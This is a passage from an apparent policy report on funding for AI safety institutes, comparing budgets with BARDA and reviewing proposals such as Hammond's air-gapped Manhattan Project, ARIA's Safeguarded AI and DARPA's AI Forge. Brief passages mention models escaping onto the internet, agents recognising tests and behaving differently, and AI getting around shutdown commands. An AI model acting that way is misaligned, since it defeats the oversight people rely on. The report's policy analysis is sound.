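Most other institutes are smaller or do different work. Japan's, founded in 2024 and hosted by a government information-technology agency, has mainly written guides on how to evaluate models and test them with simulated attacks. Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University and researches testing methods. Canada's divides its research between a government laboratory and outside academics, whom it funds through the research organization CIFAR. South Korea put its institute inside a public electronics research laboratory, and France linked existing public bodies without creating a new one. Germany has also established an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. Several of these bodies have run joint tests through an international network formed in 2024. The tests help them compare methods, but the network can't compel a company to cooperate.

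### Why the evaluator should not pay for the work it judges

If governments decide to pay for AI safety technology, they might want to give the money to their AI safety institutes, which already employ people who understand the models. The main argument against this is that officials who have spent heavily on a product have a motive to believe it works. When HHS ordered VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, an HHS official was far more optimistic than industry experts. The FDA, which had not bought the vaccine, put the next trial on hold.

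A similar conflict could arise in AI. If an institute spent $50 million on software for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, then tested the software and found that it missed most cases, the institute would have to tell the legislature that it had spent the money badly. A developer hoping for a contract from the institute might also be less willing to reveal its own faults to it.

Separation also has disadvantages. Experts who can run these tests are scarce, and a funding agency without any of them would struggle to choose good projects. Separate agencies may also fail to agree on requirements early enough, as happened in the VaxGen case. The evaluator could reduce that risk by publishing its tests before the funder signs any contracts, while still leaving the choice of contractor to others.

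IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that would let companies and philanthropies fund some of NIST's activities, including CAISSI's fellowships and partnerships. The foundation could help with hiring, but gifts from AI developers whose models CAISSI tests would also raise a problem, so it would need strict rules on them.

Britain's institute already funds research as well as testing models. This conflict of interest is limited while the institute mostly tests commercial models and its grants mostly go to early-stage research. The conflict would become more serious if developers built their safeguards on methods the institute had paid for, because its testers would then be judging the results of its own grants.

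## How large are AI safety institutes beside the older agencies?

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave BARDA $1.05 billion and allowed up to $10 million for the American AI center. Britain's institute has about eight times as much as the American center, which is still less than a tenth of BARDA's budget. These bodies spend their money on very different things, so the gap doesn't by itself show that governments spend too little on AI safety.

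### The budgets side by side

The amounts for BARDA and Project BioShield come from ASPR's 2026 operating plan and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The American center's request comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The British institute's budget of about $80 million is inferred from an Associated Press report in November, cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the American center's $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

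The NASA and DTRA rows use older figures and give only a rough sense of scale. All amounts are in US dollars, and the years beside them are fiscal years. A dash means the comparison lacks a figure, not that the agency keeps it secret.

| Body | Latest appropriation | Request for 2027 | Staff | Share spent outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,050 million (2026) | $654 million | — | About 90% | ASPR |
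| Project BioShield | $850 million (2026) | $725 million | BARDA runs it | Nearly all | ASPR |
| NASA planetary defense office | $90 million for NEO Surveyor alone (2023) | — | One full-time civil servant, plus part-time help (2025) | Most | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| DTRA, whole agency | $1.9 billion (first-year budget, 1999) | — | 2,110 positions (1998) | — | Harahan and Bennett |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction, within DTRA | Up to $400 million (1992) | — | 59 (1998) | Probably most | Harahan; Harahan and Bennett |
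| CAISSI | Up to $10 million (2026) | $27 million | Not listed separately | 37% of the requested increase | Roll Call; NIST |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year (2026, implied) | — | — | — | ABC News |

The share of BARDA's budget spent outside the government is an estimate. Its federal salaries and expenses are about $105 million, a tenth of its 2026 budget, so most of the rest probably goes to companies and other contractors. BioShield is a fund for buying products, so nearly all of its money leaves the government.

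Headcount is a poor guide to an agency's size. The NASA office had one full-time civil servant, yet one of its projects received nine times the budget of CAISI, the American AI center, in 2023. CAISI's headcount is harder to determine because NIST counts the center's staff within an AI program that had 93 positions in 2026.

### What Congress has done with the 2027 requests

The president's request would cut BARDA's budget line by $396 million, or 38 percent. Part of that cut is an accounting change, because ASPR wants to pay most of its staff from a new account and would move the $105 million for BARDA's salaries and expenses there. Counting that money, BARDA would have about $759 million, a cut of 28 percent. BioShield would lose about 15 percent.

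ASPR says BARDA would aim for the same results as in 2026, but doesn't explain in its summary how BARDA would achieve them with over a quarter less money. The request would increase funding for making essential medicines and their ingredients in the United States.

In June the House Appropriations Committee (2026) rejected both cuts. Its bill would provide $1,060 million for BARDA, $880 million for buying countermeasures and $1,060 million for the Strategic National Stockpile, all slightly more than in 2026. The bill keeps BARDA's administrative expenses in the same account, so the $1,060 million for BARDA is comparable with the $1,050 million for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its health and defense bills on November 16, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began.

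A different bill funds NASA and NIST. The House committee approved its version on May 13, but the full House had not passed it when the Senate committee released a draft in mid-November (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The administration requested $18.8 billion for NASA, and both committees proposed more than $24 billion.

The Senate draft also includes $1.1 billion for NIST, compared with a request of $854 million. But the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists no amount for the AI center, so the larger total doesn't guarantee the center its requested increase.

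### Why the American center has three different budgets

People quote the center's budget as $10 million, $15 million or $27 million, and each figure has a basis.

The $10 million in the 2026 appropriation is a maximum, so NIST could give the center less. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement accompanying the law, which directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the center.

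IFP's $15 million figure includes part of a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computing, lent the center $10 million to spend over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and IFP adds half of it to the 2026 appropriation. The loan was for developing tests and good practices so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the center's current mandate. The loan is also temporary, so the center would need a larger appropriation in 2027 to keep spending at the same rate.

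The $27 million is the president's request for 2027. NIST describes it as a base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million, but doesn't explain why the base is $11 million when Congress provided at most $10 million. Inflation probably isn't the reason, because NIST's adjustment for its whole AI program is less than 2 percent.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations. NIST would create 34 positions but expects vacancies to reduce that to the equivalent of 25 full-time workers in the first year. With the extra money, NIST planned to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year by 2029. These targets look doubtful now, since the center had stopped publishing its research by November.

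About $5.9 million of the increase, or 37 percent, would go to research contracts, outside services and grants, slightly more than the $5.1 million for the new staff's pay and benefits. The $5.9 million is less than the two machines on the Cape Ray cost, so the center could fund a few research projects but not order a major product.

Congress could also set a higher ceiling for later years. Representative Obernolte called the $20 million a year in the House Science Committee's bill "insufficient," and he offered, then withdrew, an amendment that would have raised it to $100 million through 2032. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed.

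The administration could find some money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests moving funds within NIST, using a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses, or having other agencies pay the center for evaluations. But the 2027 request would also cut NIST's programs in quantum technology and biotechnology by about a third each, so money moved within NIST would come from laboratories already facing cuts.

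### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimates how much money the center needs by pricing the tasks the administration had already given it. Most of the cost is staff. IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It estimates the staff needed for four areas of work, for a total of $52 million. At $350,000 each, that would pay for about 150 people.

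Leaders, support staff and general overhead are additional costs. IFP sets contracts and grants at 10 percent of the cost of all staff and overhead, and computing at 8 percent. The total of $84 million is therefore 1.18 times the cost of staff and overhead, so staff and overhead come to about $71 million. The last three amounts in the table follow from this calculation.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---:|
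| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leaders, support staff and overhead | About $19 million |
| Contracts and grants | About $7 million |
| Computing | About $6 million |
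| Total | $84 million |

Developing and running evaluations would take almost three-quarters of the $52 million. The smallest item, at $3.5 million, is the closest to developing protective technology. It includes work with outside researchers on how models operate internally, how to control them and how to make them resist attack. The center would also have only about $7 million in total to commission outside work. IFP wants the government to understand AI well enough to make good decisions, and isn't proposing a mission agency. Its larger center would do much more testing than the present one but would still depend on others to fix the problems it found.

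The estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody knows how to test reliably for hidden malicious behavior, and IFP thinks many more people could usefully work on the problem. It kept its staffing figures conservative because people outside the government can do much of this work. IFP also expects some of the cost of building tests to fall, since a test can go years without a major update, but that may be optimistic given how quickly models are improving.

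IFP also priced a more limited center at $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and write basic standards but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign governments. The president's request for 2027 is close to this amount. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

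### Why government pay is a problem

The $195,200 salary in IFP's estimate is the 2025 maximum for Washington on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. NIST's request is based on lower salaries, about $144,000 for most of the new technical staff and about $169,000 for the more senior ones.

IFP thinks the center will need to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the General Schedule allows to compete with AI companies. NIST can do so through special pay authorities for senior scientific and technical staff, or by hiring outside the normal federal system. The House Science Committee's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, because the right number was unclear.

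Paying each of the center's 150 specialists another $100,000 a year would cost $15 million, more than its entire 2026 appropriation. A mission agency can partly avoid this problem by paying a company or university for a result and letting them set the salaries, though the agency still needs some experts of its own.

### Three ratios and what they leave out

BARDA's 2026 appropriation is 105 times the American center's, or 70 times if half the loan is counted. Much of the difference comes from the cost of medicines. BARDA's first contract for the smallpox drug TPOXX would have funded the center for 43 years. Testing an AI model requires experts and computing time, but nobody has to manufacture anything or replace it when it expires.

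The FDA's work on medical countermeasures is a fairer comparison, since the FDA evaluates products that others develop. It received $261 million for this work in fiscal 2025, about 26 times the center's 2026 appropriation. The match isn't exact, because the FDA also decides whether companies can sell the products. But comparing the center with another evaluator instead of BARDA removes about three-quarters of the apparent gap.

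Outside spending is more relevant to the difference between a mission agency and a testing body. BARDA has roughly $945 million a year to commission work outside the government, while IFP's larger center would have about $7 million, a ratio of about 135 to one. This gap doesn't show that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI safety projects are ready for funding.

The British institute's budget is about eight times the American center's. This is the closest of the three comparisons because both bodies test models, although the British institute also gives research grants. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to an evaluation center as Britain does. That seems high, because if Britain spends about $80 million, the American government's budget would have to be more than ten times Britain's. IFP's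 brief doesn't show the calculation. Scaling by government budget is also questionable, because testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Money outside the institutes

These comparisons leave out public money for AI safety spent outside the institutes. The rest of NIST's AI program, for instance, received $46 million in 2026 if the center got its full $10 million. Some of that work concerns the security and reliability of AI, but some is ordinary measurement research. Other agencies can also lend specialists to the center. IFP expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so its $84 million figure excludes part of the cost. Governments have started or proposed separate research programs too, including a much larger center called CAISI+.

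The older agencies also share their work with other agencies. HHS received $6.7 billion in 2025 for medical countermeasures and related activities, spread across the NIH, ASPR, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. BARDA's own appropriation was less than a sixth of that. If other public AI programs are added to CAISSI's budget, a fair comparison would also add these agencies' shares of the HHS money to BARDA's.

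AI companies pay for safety research themselves, whereas a company has little reason to develop a smallpox drug without government money. Spending on AI safety is hard to count, because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, might count as safety research or as product development. A government doesn't need to pay for work that companies would do anyway, but it may have a reason to pay for a defense that all of them could use and none wants to fund alone.

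### Well-funded agencies report large gaps too

An agency with a large budget can still be short of money. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (July 2026) puts the cost of meeting the government's civilian countermeasure goals at $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short. ASPR says Congress has never appropriated enough to meet all the requirements.

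Most of the gap is in a budget line that combines BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza. Officials estimated that these programs would need $13.7 billion in 2027, but the president's request for them is about $1.7 billion, or one-eighth as much. Both numbers came from the same division of HHS in the same year. They differ because the officials who estimated the need did not have to weigh it against the government's other spending, as people preparing a budget request must.

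ASPR says the stockpile's budget hasn't kept pace with the cost of storing and replacing the products BARDA helps develop. Two products have moved from BioShield's budget to the stockpile's, and up to 11 more are due to follow by 2029. If the stockpile's budget can't cover a product that has no commercial market, its maker may stop producing it, and the government could lose what it spent on development.

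Prashant Yadav, a health supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*) that the budget lacks a cohesive plan of action. He argued that too many agencies share responsibility for the government to set clear priorities, which will matter most if Congress provides only part of the money. IFP's estimate for the AI center is more useful here because it lists the work the center would have to drop if it received $26 million instead of $84 million.

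## What large public AI safety research programs have been proposed or started?

Britain has committed £59 million to a research program on mathematical tools for checking AI's work. Britain and other funders have also given £27 million in grants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The United States has started a program called AI Forge, but the program had no active projects in August 2026. Advocates have asked for much more, in some cases several billion dollars.

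### Building powerful AI or making it safe

Some proposals for a "Manhattan Project" or "Operation Warp Speed" for AI would have the government build more powerful AI, while others would have it make AI safe. In July 2025, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye called for a government project to build more powerful AI in a Washington Examiner article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*. He wanted a system that could fit ten years of progress in AI research into one year. The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power, fund a few ambitious projects and keep out foreign spies. He did not include research on whether the finished system would do what people wanted.

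The Energy Department's Genesis Mission also aims to extend what AI can do, in this case for science. Its first-year group has 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some of them may make AI more reliable, but that isn't the program's main purpose, so counting its budget as safety spending would be misleading.

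### Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond's plan is harder to classify because it includes both. Hammond proposed it in Politico in May 2023 and gave more detail in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The project would have five functions:

- bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
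- build government data centers with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet;
- compel the companies to work together on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those data centers;
- give outside scientists large models to study;
- run a computing service on which agencies could train models for their own use.

Officials in the Energy Department, or in a civilian agency such as NIST, would oversee the work. They would sort AI research into three levels of risk. Companies could continue low-risk work, including nearly all their existing products, as before. Companies developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans and accept tests and outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in the government's data centers.

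Hammond thought "several billion dollars" would be enough for the government to train models larger than any company could profitably build. Researchers could then see dangerous abilities years before they appeared in products. The original Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in today's money, while GPT-4 cost at most $200 million to train.

Hammond acknowledged that such a project might accidentally create a superintelligence, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. This is a serious weakness in a safety plan, because if the isolation failed, the government would have caused the disaster it was trying to prevent. The budget of a few billion dollars also looks too small now, and would probably no longer put the government far ahead of industry. Within about two years of Hammond's essay, a single company, xAI, had a cluster of 200,000 AI chips.

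Congress has not set up anything like this. CAISSI's testing agreements are a small, voluntary version of the first function. AI Forge plans to give university researchers access to leading models, which is part of the fourth function.

### Fox's alignment fund

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, proposed funding research instead of regulating AI companies. He argued that politicians had little to gain from regulating AI while the public gave it so little attention. He thought research was easier to agree on because it was cheap and nobody wants cyberattacks on power grids or engineered pandemics.

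Fox put the world's spending on alignment research at less than $400 million a year. To get this rough upper limit, Fox started with another analyst's estimate of $176 million for spending by philanthropies, companies and universities, then added $100 million for AI safety institutes and a generous margin for error.

The proposed Global Alignment Fund would collect 1 percent of government research spending in the 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or promised to. Those countries have a combined GDP of about $60 trillion, and Fox assumes that their governments pay for about 20 percent of all research and development. If research and development averages 3 percent of GDP, the fund would receive

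$60 trillion × 0.03 × 0.20 × 0.01 = $3.6 billion a year,

or about nine times the existing total. It would also be more than three times BARDA's 2026 appropriation.

Researchers probably could not use so much money well at first. Britain's Alignment Project invited proposals in 2025, offering at most £1 million for each, and received just over 800. Funding all of them at the maximum, including the many that reviewers rejected, would have cost roughly $1 billion. A larger fund would attract more people to the field, but training them takes years.

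Fox doesn't assume that alignment is solvable. If a major effort failed, policymakers would at least learn that they could not rely on a technical solution. But this is only true if the effort was well run, since a badly managed program could fail even if the problem were solvable. Fox leaves open who would manage the fund, and suggests that governments could build an international laboratory, fund projects directly or give tax credits to companies.

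Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several co-authors have called for companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety. A percentage target grows with AI spending, but it also gives funders an incentive to relabel existing work as safety research.

### A research consortium and a larger testing center

Two memos from the Federation of American Scientists give more detail about who would do the work. In June 2025, Kraprayoon proposed that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, lead a consortium of government, companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on problems the companies face in deploying AI, and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results. The agencies would use other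 transaction agreements to avoid the usual contracting rules.

The memo also proposed a fellowship costing about $40 million a year. Some fellows would do research as doctoral students or postdocs, and others would spend a fixed term choosing small projects and funding them quickly. Kraprayoon suggested that agencies could start right away by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money into security and reliability. This wouldn't require a new law, but each agency would have to cut something else.

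The other memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed expanding CAISI into CAISI+, which would stay within the Commerce Department. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. IFP's $84 million estimate for a larger center falls within that annual range. CAISI+ would test models, research alignment and security, and warn the president about emergencies. In a crisis, its director could call an emergency meeting of senior national security officials.

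A secure computing facility would probably account for much of the setup cost. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. But some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Other tests would use secret information about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a facility that could withstand attacks by foreign governments, and says existing data centers aren't secure enough.

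Under the memo's schedule, CAISI+ was to reach full capacity by early 2027, with 80 to 150 technical staff. But even the president's 2027 request for the center is less than half of the memo's lowest annual estimate. CAISI+ would also fund some research, but the memo gives no budget for outside work. Most of the tasks it describes in detail are testing and emergency advice, so CAISI+ would be a much stronger testing body with some research of its own.

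The America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's AI policies, also wants a bigger center. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommended $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, which it said had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. This budget is similar to the other group's, though their reasons are rather different. The center would help other agencies with technical problems, forecast AI progress, write standards and act as industry's point of contact with the government. The institute presents all this as a way to win the AI race, and commissioning safety technology isn't one of its four priorities for the center.

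### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious bill so far comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. People who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

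*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes a board of expert advisers but no research program or budget. The proposed department would be a regulator with far more power than CAISSI. As the summary describes it, though, the department would depend on others to work out how to remove a dangerous ability, much as the European Union's AI Office does. When the sponsors announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear. The bill has not become law.

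A separate House bill would create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. It was introduced on June 15, 2026, and sent to the Oversight Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323 (119th) Legislative Design*.

An earlier Senate bill would create an AI testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day, according to BillTrack50, which lists the bill as in committee since September 29, 2025. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and would report to Congress every year. Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of the bill's backers, said in a press release quoted by FedScoop that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market. The program would give the government the access that CAISSI has to negotiate for, but it would use that access for testing rather than research.

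*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Representative Brad Sherman's office, describes a bill about the possibility that AI will develop its own ambitions, rather than the possibility that bad people will use it as a tool. Sherman's office says almost nobody is studying how to prevent AI from developing such ambitions. That is an exaggeration, since researchers in Britain, the United States and elsewhere work on closely related problems, but their funding is tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more powerful.

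### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its funders include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, along with philanthropies and AI companies. New partners later added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

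Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 proposals. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full versions. Sixty received grants in the first announcement, about one in 13 of the original proposals. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

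The projects range from AI design to economics. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should give more predictable results, which might make it possible to steer training toward safer models.

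The program's awards are research grants, although the institute's experts advise grantees throughout. Applicants chose the research questions, and nobody has promised to use the results. Letting applicants choose makes sense when no one knows which approach to alignment will work, and £27 million spread over 60 projects funds many approaches. Few of the projects could afford large experiments on leading models without the computing credits the program can also provide.

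OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have also contributed. The institute tests models from some of these companies, so their gifts create a conflict of interest, as gifts to the proposed NIST Foundation would. Giving the money to outside researchers reduces the conflict, but the institute could still lose funding for a program it runs.

When the institute announced the grants, it said a second round would open in the summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

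### Safeguarded AI and its changes of plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, runs the £59 million Safeguarded AI program. The program started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its main method is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a stated rule.

Testing covers only the cases that someone tries. Engineers might send a million messages through a firewall and find that it blocks every forbidden one, yet the next forbidden message could still get through. A proof can show that no message will break the firewall's rule. A small, trusted program can check the proof, even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. But the proof covers only the rule as people wrote it and the system as they described it, so people still have to check both carefully.

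ARIA originally planned to place a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the outside world. If the AI controlled a power grid, for example, the gatekeeper would check each proposed action against a mathematical model of the grid and allow it only with a proof that the risk of harm was low enough. The program's founders hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to require such gatekeepers for all powerful AI.

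By November 2025, ARIA was about to choose a team to train specialized AI for the gatekeeper system. But the program's director, David Dalrymple, had come to think that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities, and that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that when he mentioned this to the chief technology officer shortly before the deadline, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for training the specialized AI to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

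ARIA then cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids and concentrated on cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. One team had already interviewed more than 80 people about how AI could make drug supply chains more reliable. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invited teams to apply by July 1, 2026, either to build and verify critical software or to attack the resulting software.

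In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann attributes the changes to AI advancing faster than the founders expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. ARIA has also concluded that it was wrong to assume developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market.

Safeguarded AI is a managed program whose director chose the goal, divided the work into parts that fit together, and could move a large share of the money when circumstances changed. A panel of grant reviewers probably couldn't do this in the middle of a competition. Acting quickly let ARIA avoid spending £18 million on something that companies would probably produce anyway. But its managers had also misjudged the pace of AI so much that they needed a new plan within two years.

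The gatekeeper was supposed to restrain a powerful AI, whereas the new plan uses verified software to protect networks and infrastructure from attackers, who may be using AI. Dalrymple reasonably considers this part of protecting the public from AI, but it would do less about a model that caused harm through access its owner had deliberately given it.

### AI Forge and the research in the Action Plan

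The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a technology program led by DARPA, working with CAISI and the NSF. The program closely resembles the consortium Kraprayoon had proposed a month earlier, though it may not have been based on that proposal. It was to study how AI systems reach their decisions (interpretability), how to control them, and how to protect them from attack. The plan also made this research part of a forthcoming national strategy for AI research. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed this but wanted more work on neglected problems, such as how multiple AI agents interact.

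DARPA and its partners called the program AI Forge. In January 2026 they met with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on what to study. The meeting produced a list of 15 research challenges, including the problem O'Brien raised. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes the list, which the agency's staff plan to update every six months.

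Several of the challenges are central to AI safety. One is to build a secure enclosure for an AI agent that may not be trustworthy. Checking every action in advance would make the agent too slow, so researchers might require approval only for the riskiest actions and check the rest afterward. Another challenge is to design better evaluations, because capable agents can recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

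Other challenges have more to do with military use. For example, DARPA wants to protect systems that keep learning during a mission, and it maintains in its report that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. The NSF says the program's hypothesis is that this research will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Safer systems would help with adoption, but an agency responsible for reducing catastrophic risk would sometimes have to recommend that nobody adopt a system.

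Nearly 130 universities responded to the first call for interest, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* page. In each round, a university may submit one short proposal addressing one challenge. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites the best teams to present their ideas and then picks the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and must demonstrate the results. The government wants the winners to release these results under open-source licenses so that anyone can use them.

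In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, program manager Marge (2026) told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million, not counting computing costs. Funding one project at that cap for each of the 15 challenges would cost $22.5 million. In August 2026, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results (GovSignals' *About AI Forge*). More than a year after the Action Plan, the government had decided what to study and found interested universities, but the research had barely begun.

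### How close these programs come to a mission agency

The three programs differ mainly in who chooses the questions and in what happens when the research ends.

| Program | Who chooses the questions | What the work should produce | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Applicants, within alignment research | Research findings | Grants |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA's program director | Open-source tools and verified software | Managed program |
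| AI Forge | DARPA, with other agencies and AI companies | Demonstrations and open-source results | Managed program |

None of these programs is a mission agency. ARIA and DARPA both have managers who can set technical goals and end projects that aren't working, but neither agency exists to reduce the risks of AI. Safeguarded AI costs an average of about £17 million a year, roughly 2 percent of BARDA's 2026 appropriation, and nothing is guaranteed to replace it after 2027. Ammann expects the most important uses of its tools to come from other people after the program ends, so ARIA is relying on them to adopt the tools.

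AI Forge comes closest in one respect, because the people who might use its results helped choose the questions. Its sponsors include the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, all of which have budgets for buying technology. But a university's award covers only a year of research, and the program ends with a demonstration to the governing council. A team that built a secure enclosure for AI agents would then have to find someone to pay to turn it into a product, and the program's rules don't commit any sponsor to buying it.

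## What could an AI safety agency with its own budget do that grants cannot?

An AI safety agency with its own budget could be the buyer that AI Forge lacks. It could also keep funding a technology until it worked and own the secure buildings that some of the work needs. Research grants do these things poorly, but other parts of the government already have the power to do most of them.

The table gives rough judgments of three alternatives to a new agency: CAISI with more money, a DARPA program, and a contract from an existing department such as Defense or Energy.

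| Task | Better-funded CAISSI | DARPA program | Contract from an existing department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a requirement and pay until someone meets it | Could write it, but would need far more contract money | Yes, up to a prototype | Yes |
| Fund rival teams and stop the losers | Possible, but it would be judging its own projects | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for routine engineering and testing | Mostly testing | Partly | Yes |
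| Own secure facilities and computing | A small facility | Usually relies on others | Yes |
| Work with government and company secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buy and deploy the result | No | Rarely | Mainly for its own use |
| Keep a trained emergency team | Yes | No | Yes, in its own field |

### Setting requirements and choosing between rivals

Suppose a researcher receives a grant to develop software that stops AI agents from leaking private data, and the software catches only half the leaks. The grant would normally end there. An agency could instead set the share of leaks the software must catch and keep funding this team or another until someone met that target.

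Writing such a requirement doesn't take a new agency. In July 2026, NIST published a draft review of the weaknesses of data centers built for AI, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A workshop agenda included a CAISI presentation on a framework for a security standard (NIST, 2026). IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends starting with current best practice and adding stricter levels later, so that governments can use the standard in procurement. But NIST has little money to pay anyone to meet such a standard.

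An agency needs a dependable budget to keep funding work until someone succeeds. The Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, ARPA-E, set aside the full cost of each project at the start, often three years' worth, because Congress might cut its budget to zero, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). DARPA had about ten times as much money and no such worry, so it could support a whole family of related technologies for decades. A small new AI agency might well be in ARPA-E's position, and so less able than DARPA to fund long-term work.

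Grant programs can support several groups working on the same problem, but their staff seldom intervene after awarding the money. ARPA-E's staff review projects every quarter and can extend, shrink or end them. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff changed projects often and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose budgets or timelines were cut were less likely to produce early results than other projects of similar final size. The managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have made early results less likely.

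### Work that earns no academic credit

University researchers need publications to advance their careers, and much of the work of securing a system would never produce one. Someone has to inspect computer parts for tampering, check suppliers and test each program before it runs. A contractor will do this if the contract pays for it. The Army engineers who adapted their equipment for the Cape Ray did similar work.

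DARPA can pay for some of this, but its programs usually stop at a demonstration. Kraprayoon suggests focused research organizations, which are usually nonprofits set up for a limited time to solve one technical problem. One could develop a secure computing environment for training large AI models. This would avoid creating an agency, but someone would have to maintain the system after the organization closed.

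### Secure facilities and secret information

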